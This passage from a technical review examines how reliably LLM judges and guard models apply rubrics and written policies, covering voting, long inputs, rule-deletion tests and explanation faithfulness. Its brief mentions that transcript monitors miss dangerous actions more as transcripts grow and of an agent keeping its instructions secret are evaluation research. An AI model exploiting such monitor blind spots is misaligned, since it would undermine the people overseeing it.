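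These numbers also depend on very few failures. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, and only 145 of the 843 coding items are labeled as failures. If the sample has the same mix, it contains about 29 failures, and balanced accuracy gives them as much weight as all the passes. Changing the verdict on one failure would then move the score by about 1.7 points, so seven changed verdicts could account for Qwen's whole gain.

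The strict prompt also changes the grading standard. The annotators accepted paraphrases and evidence scattered across a record, but this prompt requires the judge to fail anything implicit. A judge that follows it should disagree with some of the annotators' labels, so part of Kimi's loss could come from following its instructions.

### What majority voting can fix

Asking the same judge several times and taking the most common verdict removes some random error, but it makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final result whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge is right about an item 70% of the time, a majority of three calls is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if the judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16% of the time.

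The RuVerBench results fit this. Voting improved accuracy on both kinds of material, and more on coding records, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Peng and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 1 for this test, so there was more randomness for voting to remove than there would be at temperature 0.

A vote among different models could in principle correct consistent errors too, provided the models make different ones. Peng and colleagues report that the error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, which they call surprisingly low. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent errors at their accuracy levels would overlap by about 4% and 7%, so the measured overlap is three to four times what chance would produce.

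*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found an even stronger pattern in the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. Combining the judges' verdicts never reliably beat the most accurate single judge. On the disputed cases that Pan, Lin and colleagues used to design their labelling, a majority vote of four judges was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone. These cases were chosen because the judges disagreed, so a vote was bound to look weak on them.

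### Can a judge be right without using the criterion?

A judge can guess the correct verdict because its prior agrees with the label or because the criterion's wording suggests it. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always saying yes, but correct guesses of this kind still raise the judge's score.

Simple baselines can show how accurate guessing is. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a baseline that gave a constant rating without reading the replies matched 60.0% of the human ratings on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies. The three LLM judges matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. On a set of answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer reached 68.1%, and no judge did significantly better or worse. Those criteria use graded scales. Specific yes-or-no criteria should be harder to guess, but it's unclear how much harder,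 because the main results for RubricEval and RuVerBench include no baseline that uses only the criterion or only the answer.

Existing labels could be used to test whether the criterion affects the judge's verdict. Many answers meet one criterion and fail another. The test would count how often the judge gets both right, as with the conflicting criteria in Multi-Crit. The test would still need a baseline that sees only the criteria, because a judge could get both right by guessing from how hard each criterion is, without reading the answer.

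A wrong verdict, like a right one, doesn't show how the judge reached it. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real item, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or mention this rule. A user asks for a secret key, and the agent refuses but cites the rule. The criterion is whether the agent avoided disclosing its instructions. The judge marked this as met because the agent had refused to reveal the key. The judge may have missed the disclosure, or it may have detected it and graded the refusal anyway. Showing the judge the relevant sentence and asking again would help distinguish these explanations.

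### Changing one aspect of the answer

A judge that relies only on a criterion's wording can't tell which of two answers to the same question meets it. To check their labelling method, Pan, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 make small edits to 253 answers to reverse whether each one met a criterion. People verified every edit, which wasn't done for the reversed answers on HealthBench. A judge that ignored the answers would score exactly 50% on this set. The paper reports accuracy on individual answers, but not how often a judge got both versions right.

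Chen and colleagues built their whole study on such edits. The criterion is always whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the evidence supports "the method may improve performance in this basin", then changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim too broad, and deleting "may" makes it too certain. Putting the sentence into a more formal style changes neither. For a judge J, a sentence x and its edited version x′, the two measures are

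S = share of style edits for which J(x) = J(x′)

R = share of meaning edits for which J(x) ≠ J(x′)

S is invariance. R is close to what earlier sections call sensitivity, but it also counts verdict changes in the wrong direction.

Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. The researchers kept a meaning edit only if most annotators agreed that it made the claim too strong, and a style edit only if most agreed that it didn't. They dropped two kinds of style edit because people couldn't agree on whether adding detail to a sentence changes what it claims. That left 246 meaning edits and 96 style edits.

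Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn each grade into a verdict. The cut-offs kept every judge at least 90% invariant and gave the averages reported earlier, S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. The next table breaks these averages down by edit.

| Edit | What it changes | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" becomes "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Claim extends to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
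| Conditions of the finding removed | Certainty | 37.9% |
| One observation becomes a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Claim covers a wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| "Substantially" or a similar word added | Certainty | 23.5% |
| "May" or a similar hedge removed | Certainty | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Style only | 8.4% |
| More formal style | Style only | 5.3% |
| Formatting | Style only | 2.9% |

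Judges missed most changes of every kind, but they noticed when a claim was made broader more often (38.3% on average) than when it was made more confident (26.2%). All seven judges showed this difference, although for one it was almost zero. The two groups overlapped, since judges caught the removal of conditions more often than two of the four changes of scope. The difficulty of noticing a deleted word can't fully explain the difference, because judges missed added words like "substantially" almost as often.

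The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that changed meaning, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%. Random variation can explain very little of the 56.1%, even though Claude Haiku repeated its exact grade on only 41% of items at temperature 0. Random variation would also have changed its verdicts after style edits, and only 8.3% of those changed.

The average of 0.319 probably makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are. A judge may lower its grade after an edit without crossing the cut-off, and the measure records no change. The annotators also had an easier task, because they saw both sentences side by side while the judges graded each sentence separately. The paper doesn't report how often people would notice a missing "may" under the same conditions as the judges. Most of the seven judges are small or cheap models. The study covers four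 domains but doesn't give separate results for each. Results could be quite different with other criteria and stronger judges.

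## Do judges lose accuracy when the material is long?

The scientific claims in the last test were only a sentence long. An AI-written research report can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the record of a coding agent's work can be longer still. The rubric may also be long, or a lot of text may separate it from the point where the judge writes its verdict.

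A judge is more likely to miss the passage that decides the verdict when the material is long. It can then reach the wrong verdict even if it applies the rubric correctly to what it noticed. A long rubric also makes it harder to find the rules that apply and combine them. Distance from the rubric could weaken its influence, leaving the judge to fall back on its prior. This is roughly what people mean when they say a model has forgotten its instructions.

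These kinds of length often increase together. If a prompt starts with the rubric, every page added to the material also moves the rubric farther from the verdict. Putting the rubric after the material removes most of that distance without shortening the material.

### Long material

Most benchmarks for judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,944 items with expert judgments and texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. They split the items in each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judges in each group.

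| Material | Average length in tokens | Accuracy as the texts get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Falls |
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 18,013 | Peaks in the second-shortest group |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 10,131 | Falls |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | Doesn't fall, and rises for some judges |
| Reasoning with a checkable answer | 3,053 | Falls |

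The effect of length therefore depends on the dataset. Accuracy fell with length on the reasoning texts, which were the shortest, but did not fall steadily on DeepResearch Bench, whose reports were about six times as long. The comparison also isn't controlled, because each group contains different texts. Long chains of reasoning often come from hard problems, and judges may do worse on them because of the difficulty rather than the length. The medical set has only about 45 comparisons per group, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 15 points either way, which could easily hide a real trend.

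The judges had no rubric in this analysis, so forgetting a rubric can't explain any of the drops.

In the main experiment, adding a rubric raised accuracy on DeepResearch Bench for all eight judge configurations, from an average of 54.8% to 70.8%. Rubrics can therefore affect verdicts on reports of this length, but part of the gain may come from ties. The study compares the scores of two reports and counts a tie as wrong unless the experts also had one, so a rubric that leads to finer-grained scores could raise accuracy by breaking ties. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 38.3%, which is worse than picking a winner at random and suggests that it tied often.

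Long answers can also mislead a judge by covering many topics. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge could mistake breadth for relevance in this way even with its instructions fully in effect.

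### Results on LongRewardBench

*LongRM* (2025) introduced LongRewardBench, a set of long contexts that each come with two answers to compare. Every model fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000 tokens, no better than guessing, on the two kinds of task the paper analyzed more closely. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested much newer judges on 243 of the benchmark's items, including Kev-4B, a small decision model of the same type as Jev. Kev-4B can't accept more than 65,536 tokens, so the table shows percentage accuracy on the 216 items it could score.

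| Judge | All lengths | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of items* | 216 | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 81.0 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 81.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 72.2 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
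| Jev 1.14 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Kev-4B | 62.5 | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time overall, with no steady decline as the material got longer. Kev-4B was about as accurate as the larger judges at 4,000 tokens, lost almost 19 points by 8,000, and was close to guessing from 16,000 on. At the longest length, the scores come from only 9 items. Kev-4B got 4 right (44.4%), which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 79%, and GPT-5.6 got 8 right (88.9%). Kev-4B's drop between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens is better supported because there were 59 items at each length, although the items were different.

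Some judges can't process long material. d1-ultra, another decision model, scored 73.8% on the items it answered but 45.9% on all 243, because it rejected most of the longest ones and Subramanian counted those as wrong. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate on examples that were too long for their context window, so they received only part of the prompt.

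Accuracy also depends on where the evidence is. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and two LLMs on questions about long texts, and all three did worst when the deciding sentence was near the middle. On one benchmark, Jev's accuracy also fell with length, from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. These tests didn't involve rubrics, but a judge searching a report for evidence has a similar task. Monitors that read very long transcripts miss dangerous actions more often as the transcripts get longer, and reminding them of the task partly helps.

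### Long rubrics

Long policies don't always make a judge less accurate. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes guard models that apply user-written policies. When the policy had 51 to 100 rules, the 8-billion-parameter version was right on 88.4% of examples. It identified the complete set of relevant rules in 77.2% of them, almost exactly its rate across all policy lengths. But the long and short policies were tested on different examples, so the long policies may have had easier examples that hid a loss of accuracy.

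Tests on tasks other than judging suggest that extra rules do reduce performance. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested how well models reasoned about scenarios when given only the relevant rules, 100 rules, or 200 rules, and performance generally declined as the number grew. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found that models followed a smaller share of their instructions as the list got longer, though they generally followed instructions in the middle of the list at least as often as the rest.

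Irrelevant text alone can cause errors. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a filter that stops coding agents from leaking sensitive data. To control for length, the researchers replaced the policy with irrelevant text, and the filter's false-alarm rate was 13.8%, compared with 1.6% with no policy. An evaluator who compares a long rubric with no rubric therefore needs a similar control to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra text.

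A long checklist can also change verdicts because of how a program combines the answers. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge answered yes-or-no checks about each report. When a report had to pass every check, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, with the judge's answers unchanged. The pass rule caused most of the failures, but someone who saw only the final verdicts might conclude that the judge couldn't handle a long rubric.

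The labels may also apply a narrower standard than the rubric. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that giving the best judge the full policy document lowered its agreement with human labels on policy compliance to 0.460, below the 0.595 to 0.672 range of the main comparison. This drop may not be due to the document's length, because the human annotators had agreed with each other only after the researchers narrowed the criterion to outcomes. A judge that applied the whole policy would have been answering a broader question than the annotators were.

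### Distance between the rubric and the verdict

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models do worse on long inputs only because they fail to find the relevant part. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short maths, coding and general-knowledge problems. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B could still do this for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

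The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces to remove the distraction. Accuracy still fell, though generally by less. Next they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question, yet accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by 8 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. Distance doesn't explain the whole loss, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17 when the blank spaces came before the facts and the facts were right beside the question.

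These were small models, now old, and none of the tasks involved judging. GPT-4o lost at most 7 points with 30,000 blank spaces. Still, the experiment suggests that a judge may apply its rubric badly even if it can quote it perfectly, so having the judge recite the rubric doesn't prove that it is using it.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues tried having the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer in a fresh, short prompt. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. A judge could copy out the evidence for each criterion in the same way, but any passage it overlooked would be missing from the second prompt.

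In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested how well agents, not judges, follow rules over many turns of conversation. Each agent read a file of eight formatting rules early in a debugging session and had to write a detailed report between 5 and 25 turns in. Mistral Large 3 always included the required incident number, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% of trials at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

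Gamage's evidence is too narrow to support the general conclusion that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. The paper gives rule-by-rule results for only 4 of its 12 models, and most of the decline comes from the bullet-point rule. Mistral still obeyed a ban on the word "however" in every trial at turn 25, and Gemma 4 31B kept nearly every rule at every length. Qwen 3.5 often broke the requirement to end each reply with a fixed tag, from the earliest test onward.

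The requirements were also easier to keep following because each reply that included the incident number stayed in the conversation as an example to copy, as Gamage acknowledges. Most judges wouldn't have this advantage, since a judge that grades one answer per call has no earlier replies to copy. A judge that grades many answers in a single conversation does have earlier replies, and an instruction such as "don't reward length" might fade there, though this is a guess based on the results on agents.

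The position of an instruction can matter even without a long conversation. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed instructions 26% of the time when they appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. The content of an instruction still mattered about four times as much as its position. *MGAL* (2026) had models fill gaps in long documents and found that accuracy improved as the instructions moved closer to the gap. Both results are reasons to state the rubric near the verdict. Stating it before the material as well seems sensible, because otherwise the judge reads the material before it has the rubric.

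Some systems also replace older text with a summary to save space. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that these summaries were more likely to keep a constraint if it appeared later in the text. If the summary drops the rubric, even a judge that recalls long text well can't follow it.

### How to test whether a judge forgot its rubric

A judge that fully follows its rubric can still lose accuracy on long prompts because it misses evidence, receives only part of the prompt or has harder material to grade. A judge that ignores its rubric at every length could have steady accuracy, so steady accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is following its rubric.

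A rubric swap repeated at several lengths would give a much clearer answer, but no one seems to have published one. Uyar's biographies were all two sentences long. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* doesn't break down its results for reversed criteria by length, and AdaGuard's policies of different lengths came with different examples.

The experiment would start with short answers and two rubrics that require different verdicts, as in Uyar's biography task. The evaluator would pad each prompt with text irrelevant to both rubrics, producing versions of perhaps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens without changing the correct verdicts. The judge would grade every version under both rubrics. The evaluator would also need a repeat run to measure random variation, and a run without a rubric because the judge's prior may change with length.

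Average accuracy wouldn't be enough to explain why a judge does worse on long prompts. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on short prompts and 70% of the time at 100,000 tokens. If it has started relying on its prior instead of the rubric, it might still be right 95% of the time under the rubric that agrees with that prior, but only 45% of the time under the other. If it has trouble finding the evidence, its accuracy might be about 70% under both.

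A judge that can't find the evidence may also guess from its prior, which would produce the same uneven pattern. At each length, the evaluator should therefore ask the judge a separate question about the deciding fact, such as which award a biography mentions. If the judge answers correctly but its verdict no longer changes with the rubric, the rubric has probably lost its effect, and it is less likely that the judge missed the evidence.

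Moving the padding would separate the effect of total length from the effect of distance between the rubric and the verdict. Padding at the start of the prompt makes it longer but leaves the rubric close to the verdict, while padding between the rubric and the verdict increases both length and distance. To test the effect of rubric length, the evaluator could add rules that don't apply to the item and leave everything else unchanged.

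## Do guard models apply the rules a user writes?

A simple way to test whether a guard model applies its written rules is to edit them. Its verdict on an item should change if the only rule the item breaks is deleted, and stay the same if rules that don't apply to the item are added. Until recently, most guard models had no written rules, so they couldn't be tested this way.

### From fixed categories to written rules

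The first guard models learned a fixed list of harm categories during training, so a company that wants different categories has to retrain the model. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) puts Google's ShieldGemma and the research model WildGuard in this group. Newer guard models such as gpt-oss-safeguard read the policy from the prompt, so a company can change the rules by editing that text.

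This also makes rubric swaps possible, which a fixed list of categories doesn't allow.

A guard model may not apply the policy in its prompt. *AdaGuard* tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories, on DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written policies. With the policy in its prompt, the guard caught 6 of the 267 violations, presumably because few of the rules matched its built-in categories.

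### Deleting only the violated rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply user-written policies, and Qwen3-4B, a small general model that they ran with and without reasoning. Each judged the same conversations in three conditions:

1. The prompt contains the full policy.
2. The prompt contains no policy.
3. The prompt contains every rule except those that the conversation violates, so the correct verdict changes from unsafe to safe.

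Suppose a shop's policy forbids its assistant from giving medical advice or recommending competitors, and the assistant recommends a competitor. The third condition removes the ban on recommending competitors but keeps the ban on medical advice, so the guard should pass the reply.

With no policy, all three judges called almost everything safe, which is the right answer when there are no rules to break. Their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points only because the researchers still scored them against the labels from the full policy.

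Removing the whole policy is a weak test because a missing policy is easy to detect. A guard could pass the test without using any of the rules, by flagging whatever seems generally harmful when there is a policy and passing everything when there isn't. Deleting one rule leaves a policy that looks normal and is often long (DynaBench policies have 13.8 rules on average), so the guard has to respond to the absence of that rule to get the verdict right.

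| Judge | Verdicts that changed to safe | Violations first flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 37 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 82% | 117 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 100 |

The last column is an estimate from the judges' published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming a test set of 543 items. A verdict can change to safe only if the judge first called the item unsafe, so the percentages must be shares of the flagged violations. Qwen3-4B flagged so few violations that its 64% could be off by about 15 points either way, but chance is still unlikely to explain DynaGuard's much lower rate.

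DynaGuard still classified 64% of the conversations as unsafe after the rule they broke was deleted. Some of those verdicts may be right, because another rule in the list could forbid the same behaviour even if the labels don't record that violation. The probe also lacks a control in which the researchers delete a rule that the conversation doesn't break, which would show how often a verdict changes simply because the list is different.

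Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. However, they compared DynaGuard with a smaller general model. To show that training eroded this ability, they would need to compare DynaGuard with the model it was trained from.

### Shuffling the rules

The researchers also changed the order of the rules on another benchmark, GuardSet-X. This shouldn't affect any verdict.

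| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard's accuracy fell the most, by 7.4 points, while GuardReasoner's rose by 6.4. The large standard deviations of the consistency rates (31 to 47 points) add no information beyond the averages, because any yes-or-no measure with those averages has exactly those standard deviations. The paper nevertheless treats them as further evidence that verdicts change arbitrarily.

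The two tests rank the models differently. DynaGuard was more consistent than plain Qwen3-4B when the order changed, but it responded much less when the violated rule was removed. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were inconsistent on about a fifth of items after a change of order alone, so some of its 64% on the removal test may reflect instability. The reasoning version did best on both tests.

Li, Zhao and Xiao built their own guard, LPG-4B, partly to fix these problems, and trained it on rule lists that kept changing. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG-4B scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%, a difference of about two items in 543. The researchers don't report how often LPG-4B's verdict changed after a rule was deleted, which would be the most direct evidence that the training fixed the problems.

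### Training on altered policies

If each kind of content has only one correct verdict in the training data, a guard can learn the verdict without using the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore trained their guard on contradictory policies. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group did something similar on a larger scale. They widened or narrowed existing rules, added exemptions and wrote new rules, then relabeled the same content under each altered policy.

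The test has 2,000 items in four equal groups. The table shows how often SingGuard, in its slower reasoning mode, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, flagged the content in each group. "Usual verdict" means the verdict under SingGuard's standard policy.

| Usual verdict | Policy in the prompt | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B flagged | SingGuard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule forbids the content | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
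| Unsafe | No rule covers the content | Safe | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Safe | A new rule forbids the content | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No rule covers the content | Safe | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The figures for the second and fourth groups are error rates, so they may include a few unusable replies.

SingGuard averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and all of the gain came from enforcing new rules. Deleting a rule tests whether a model passes normally unsafe content that the policy doesn't cover, and SingGuard was no better at this than Qwen3-VL-8B.

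The rules still had more influence on SingGuard than on Qwen3-VL-8B. For normally unsafe content, SingGuard's flagging rate was 48 percentage points higher when a rule forbade the content than when none did, compared with 26 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. For normally safe content, the differences were 49 and 32 points. The difference would be 0 for a guard that ignored the rules and 100 for one that followed them perfectly. These measures are rough because the groups may contain different content.

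### Making the guard name the broken rules

AdaGuard has to list every rule an agent broke, or report that the agent broke none. Its 10,939 training examples include pairs in which either the policy or the agent's actions change while the other stays the same. The rules' labels and order also vary, so the guard can't rely on rule 7 always being about privacy.

During reinforcement learning, a complete and correct list earns 1 point. An incomplete or wrong list earns

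Reward = −0.5 + set overlap + 0.25 × sequence overlap

Both overlaps run from 0 to 1. If an agent broke rules 2 and 5 and the guard lists only rule 2, each overlap is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.33. If the guard lists neither rule, the reward is −0.5. If the reward depended only on the overall verdict, the partial list would count as fully correct.

On 1,000 test examples, half of them violations, AdaGuard-8B reached the right overall verdict 89.5% of the time and gave the exact list of violated rules 77.1% of the time. The second figure overstates how well it identifies violated rules, because an empty list is correct for every compliant example. The published scores imply that the guard flagged 411 of the 500 violations but gave the exact list for only about 287 of them. If the guard gets the verdict right but names the wrong rule, a company won't know which rule to revise when users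 complain.

### A retention limit cut from 90 days to 30

The results above are averages, and a single edited rule can be easier to interpret. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) cut the maximum time an agent may keep public analytics data from 90 days to 30. A request to keep data for 90 days should therefore change from allowed to forbidden, while a request for 14 days should stay allowed.

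Jev-Guard is a small classifier with two outputs. One chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and the other between "safe" and "unsafe".

| Days requested | Limit | Correct verdict | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | Allowed | Compliant | Safe |
| 90 | 30 | Forbidden | Compliant | Unsafe |
| 14 | 90 | Allowed | Compliant | Unsafe |
| 14 | 30 | Allowed | Compliant | Unsafe |

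The first output missed the change in all six versions of the 90-day request. The second caught it every time, so an evaluator who checked only the requests whose verdict should change would rate it perfect. But it rejected 14 days while accepting 90 under the same policy, so it wasn't applying the limit. It may have checked whether the number in the request matched the number in the policy. A request for 30 days under the 30-day limit would test this.

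The first output did better on other rules. When the policy stopped allowing announcements to partner companies, its verdict changed correctly in all six cases. It was also right in all six cases for each of the rules on publication and storage region, but in only three of six for rules on authorising security work. Overall, it was right in 21 of 30 cases. With only five kinds of rule, the confidence interval runs from 30% to 100%, so the total is weak evidence of how the guard would handle a sixth kind.

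### Reading rules or recognising familiar policies?

Training a guard on altered policies could teach it to read whatever rules it receives, or could only add to the policies it recognises. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using guards for images. Its test has 16 policies from families used in training and 12 held-out ones. A policy for medical education might allow nudity that a family-safe policy forbids, so the same image can need different verdicts.

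Their training uses matched pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. The pair adds a penalty of

max(0, m − [score under the blocking policy − score under the allowing policy])

where the score measures how strongly the model favours "unsafe" and m is a required margin. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m. Without this part of the training, the larger guard's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

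The paired score in the table counts a pair only if the guard is right under both policies.

| Judge | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Paired score, familiar | Paired score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
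| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| Humans | 88.0 | 90.0 | – | – |

The trained guards lost 16 and 26 points of accuracy on held-out policies. People and the two general models did slightly better on those policies, so the guards' losses weren't simply due to harder policies. A good part of the guards' accuracy therefore depended on familiarity with the policies. But the 7B guard's paired score on held-out policies rose from 0 to 70.4, so it must also have learned something that applies to new policies. The smaller guard learned less that applies to new policies, though it did just as well on familiar ones.

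Results from text guards are similarly mixed. AdaGuard-8B beat DynaGuard-8B by 25 points on AdaGuard's own test set, but DynaGuard won by 3 points on DynaBench, the benchmark it was built for. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from one benchmark to a small guard's training, which raised the guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but brought only minor gains on two others. Both results suggest that guards do better on familiar policies. But training on some policies can also help a guard apply others. AdaGuard-8B started as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the fixed-category guard that caught 6 of DynaBench's 267 violations. After training on other policies, it caught 200.

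*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Its guard for web agents trained on four domains and was tested on a fifth, with each of the five held out in turn. Accuracy was about 93% in domains it had trained on and 90.8% in new ones.

These results may differ from the image guards' because the rules covered a new domain. Such rules needn't contradict anything the guard has learned, whereas a new policy on nudity changes a boundary it has already learned. This would fit the earlier finding that safety judges handled an unrelated rule about ball sports better than a modified definition of safety. If so, a guard's accuracy in new domains is weak evidence that it will apply a rule its own company has changed.

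### What a test on unseen rules would need

To test whether a guard model can apply unfamiliar rules, developers should hold out whole types of condition from training, as well as subjects. A guard trained on hundreds of rules about permitted recipients has been trained on the same comparison many times, even if the test names a new company. Developers could leave all time limits out of training, then test the guard on them. They rarely know everything a general model was trained on, so some of the test rules should be invented and arbitrary.

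The evaluator should test rule edits that forbid something previously allowed as well as edits that allow something previously forbidden, because SingGuard improved only on the first kind. Each edit also needs cases on the permitted side of the new boundary, like the 14-day requests, and the evaluator should count how often the guard judges every case for an edit correctly.

The labels have to come from the edited rules. Song and colleagues had three models record facts about each image, such as whether the setting was medical, and used the majority answer for each fact. A program then applied each policy to those facts, so a label changed only when a rule changed. People still need to check the facts, and after deleting a rule they should confirm that no remaining rule covers the same behaviour.

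The developer should also run the test on the model before policy training. Otherwise, they could attribute a high score to the training when the model already had the ability, or mistake a low score, like DynaGuard's 36%, for damage done by the training.

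## Can a judge's explanation show which criteria decided the verdict?

AdaGuard has to name the rules that an agent broke, and most LLM judges can explain their verdicts when prompted. Reading an explanation takes much less work than editing the rubric and grading everything again. But a judge can cite the rubric for a verdict it reached in some other way, and what it cites may even be true of the reply. For example, a judge that fails a reply for its blunt tone under a rubric about accuracy and completeness can cite incompleteness, because almost every reply leaves something out.

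An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the judge reached the verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites evidence that training makes models' explanations of their own outputs more plausible but somewhat less faithful, and that the concepts in an explanation can differ from those that change the output. To test whether a judge's explanations are faithful, researchers can change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

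### Labels that change the verdict but not the explanation

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of answers with an invented label on each. For example, they labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers and asked again. Other labels described the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity, or attributed the answer to a human or an AI. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions (from the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of stories (from LitBench).

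The paper describes its verdict shift as the share of verdicts that change, but its tables report a net difference:

Shift = (how often the judge picks the first answer with one labelling) − (how often it picks the first answer with the labels swapped)

If 40 verdicts out of 100 move towards the newer label and 10 move towards the older one, the shift is 30 points, even though 50 verdicts changed. The shift is therefore a minimum for the share of verdicts that changed. It also needs less correction for disagreement between repeat runs than a flip rate does.

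The table shows the results for stories. Positive shifts are towards the newer story or the more educated author, and "mentioned" is the share of explanations that refer to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift in points | Date: mentioned | Education: shift in points | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
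| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |

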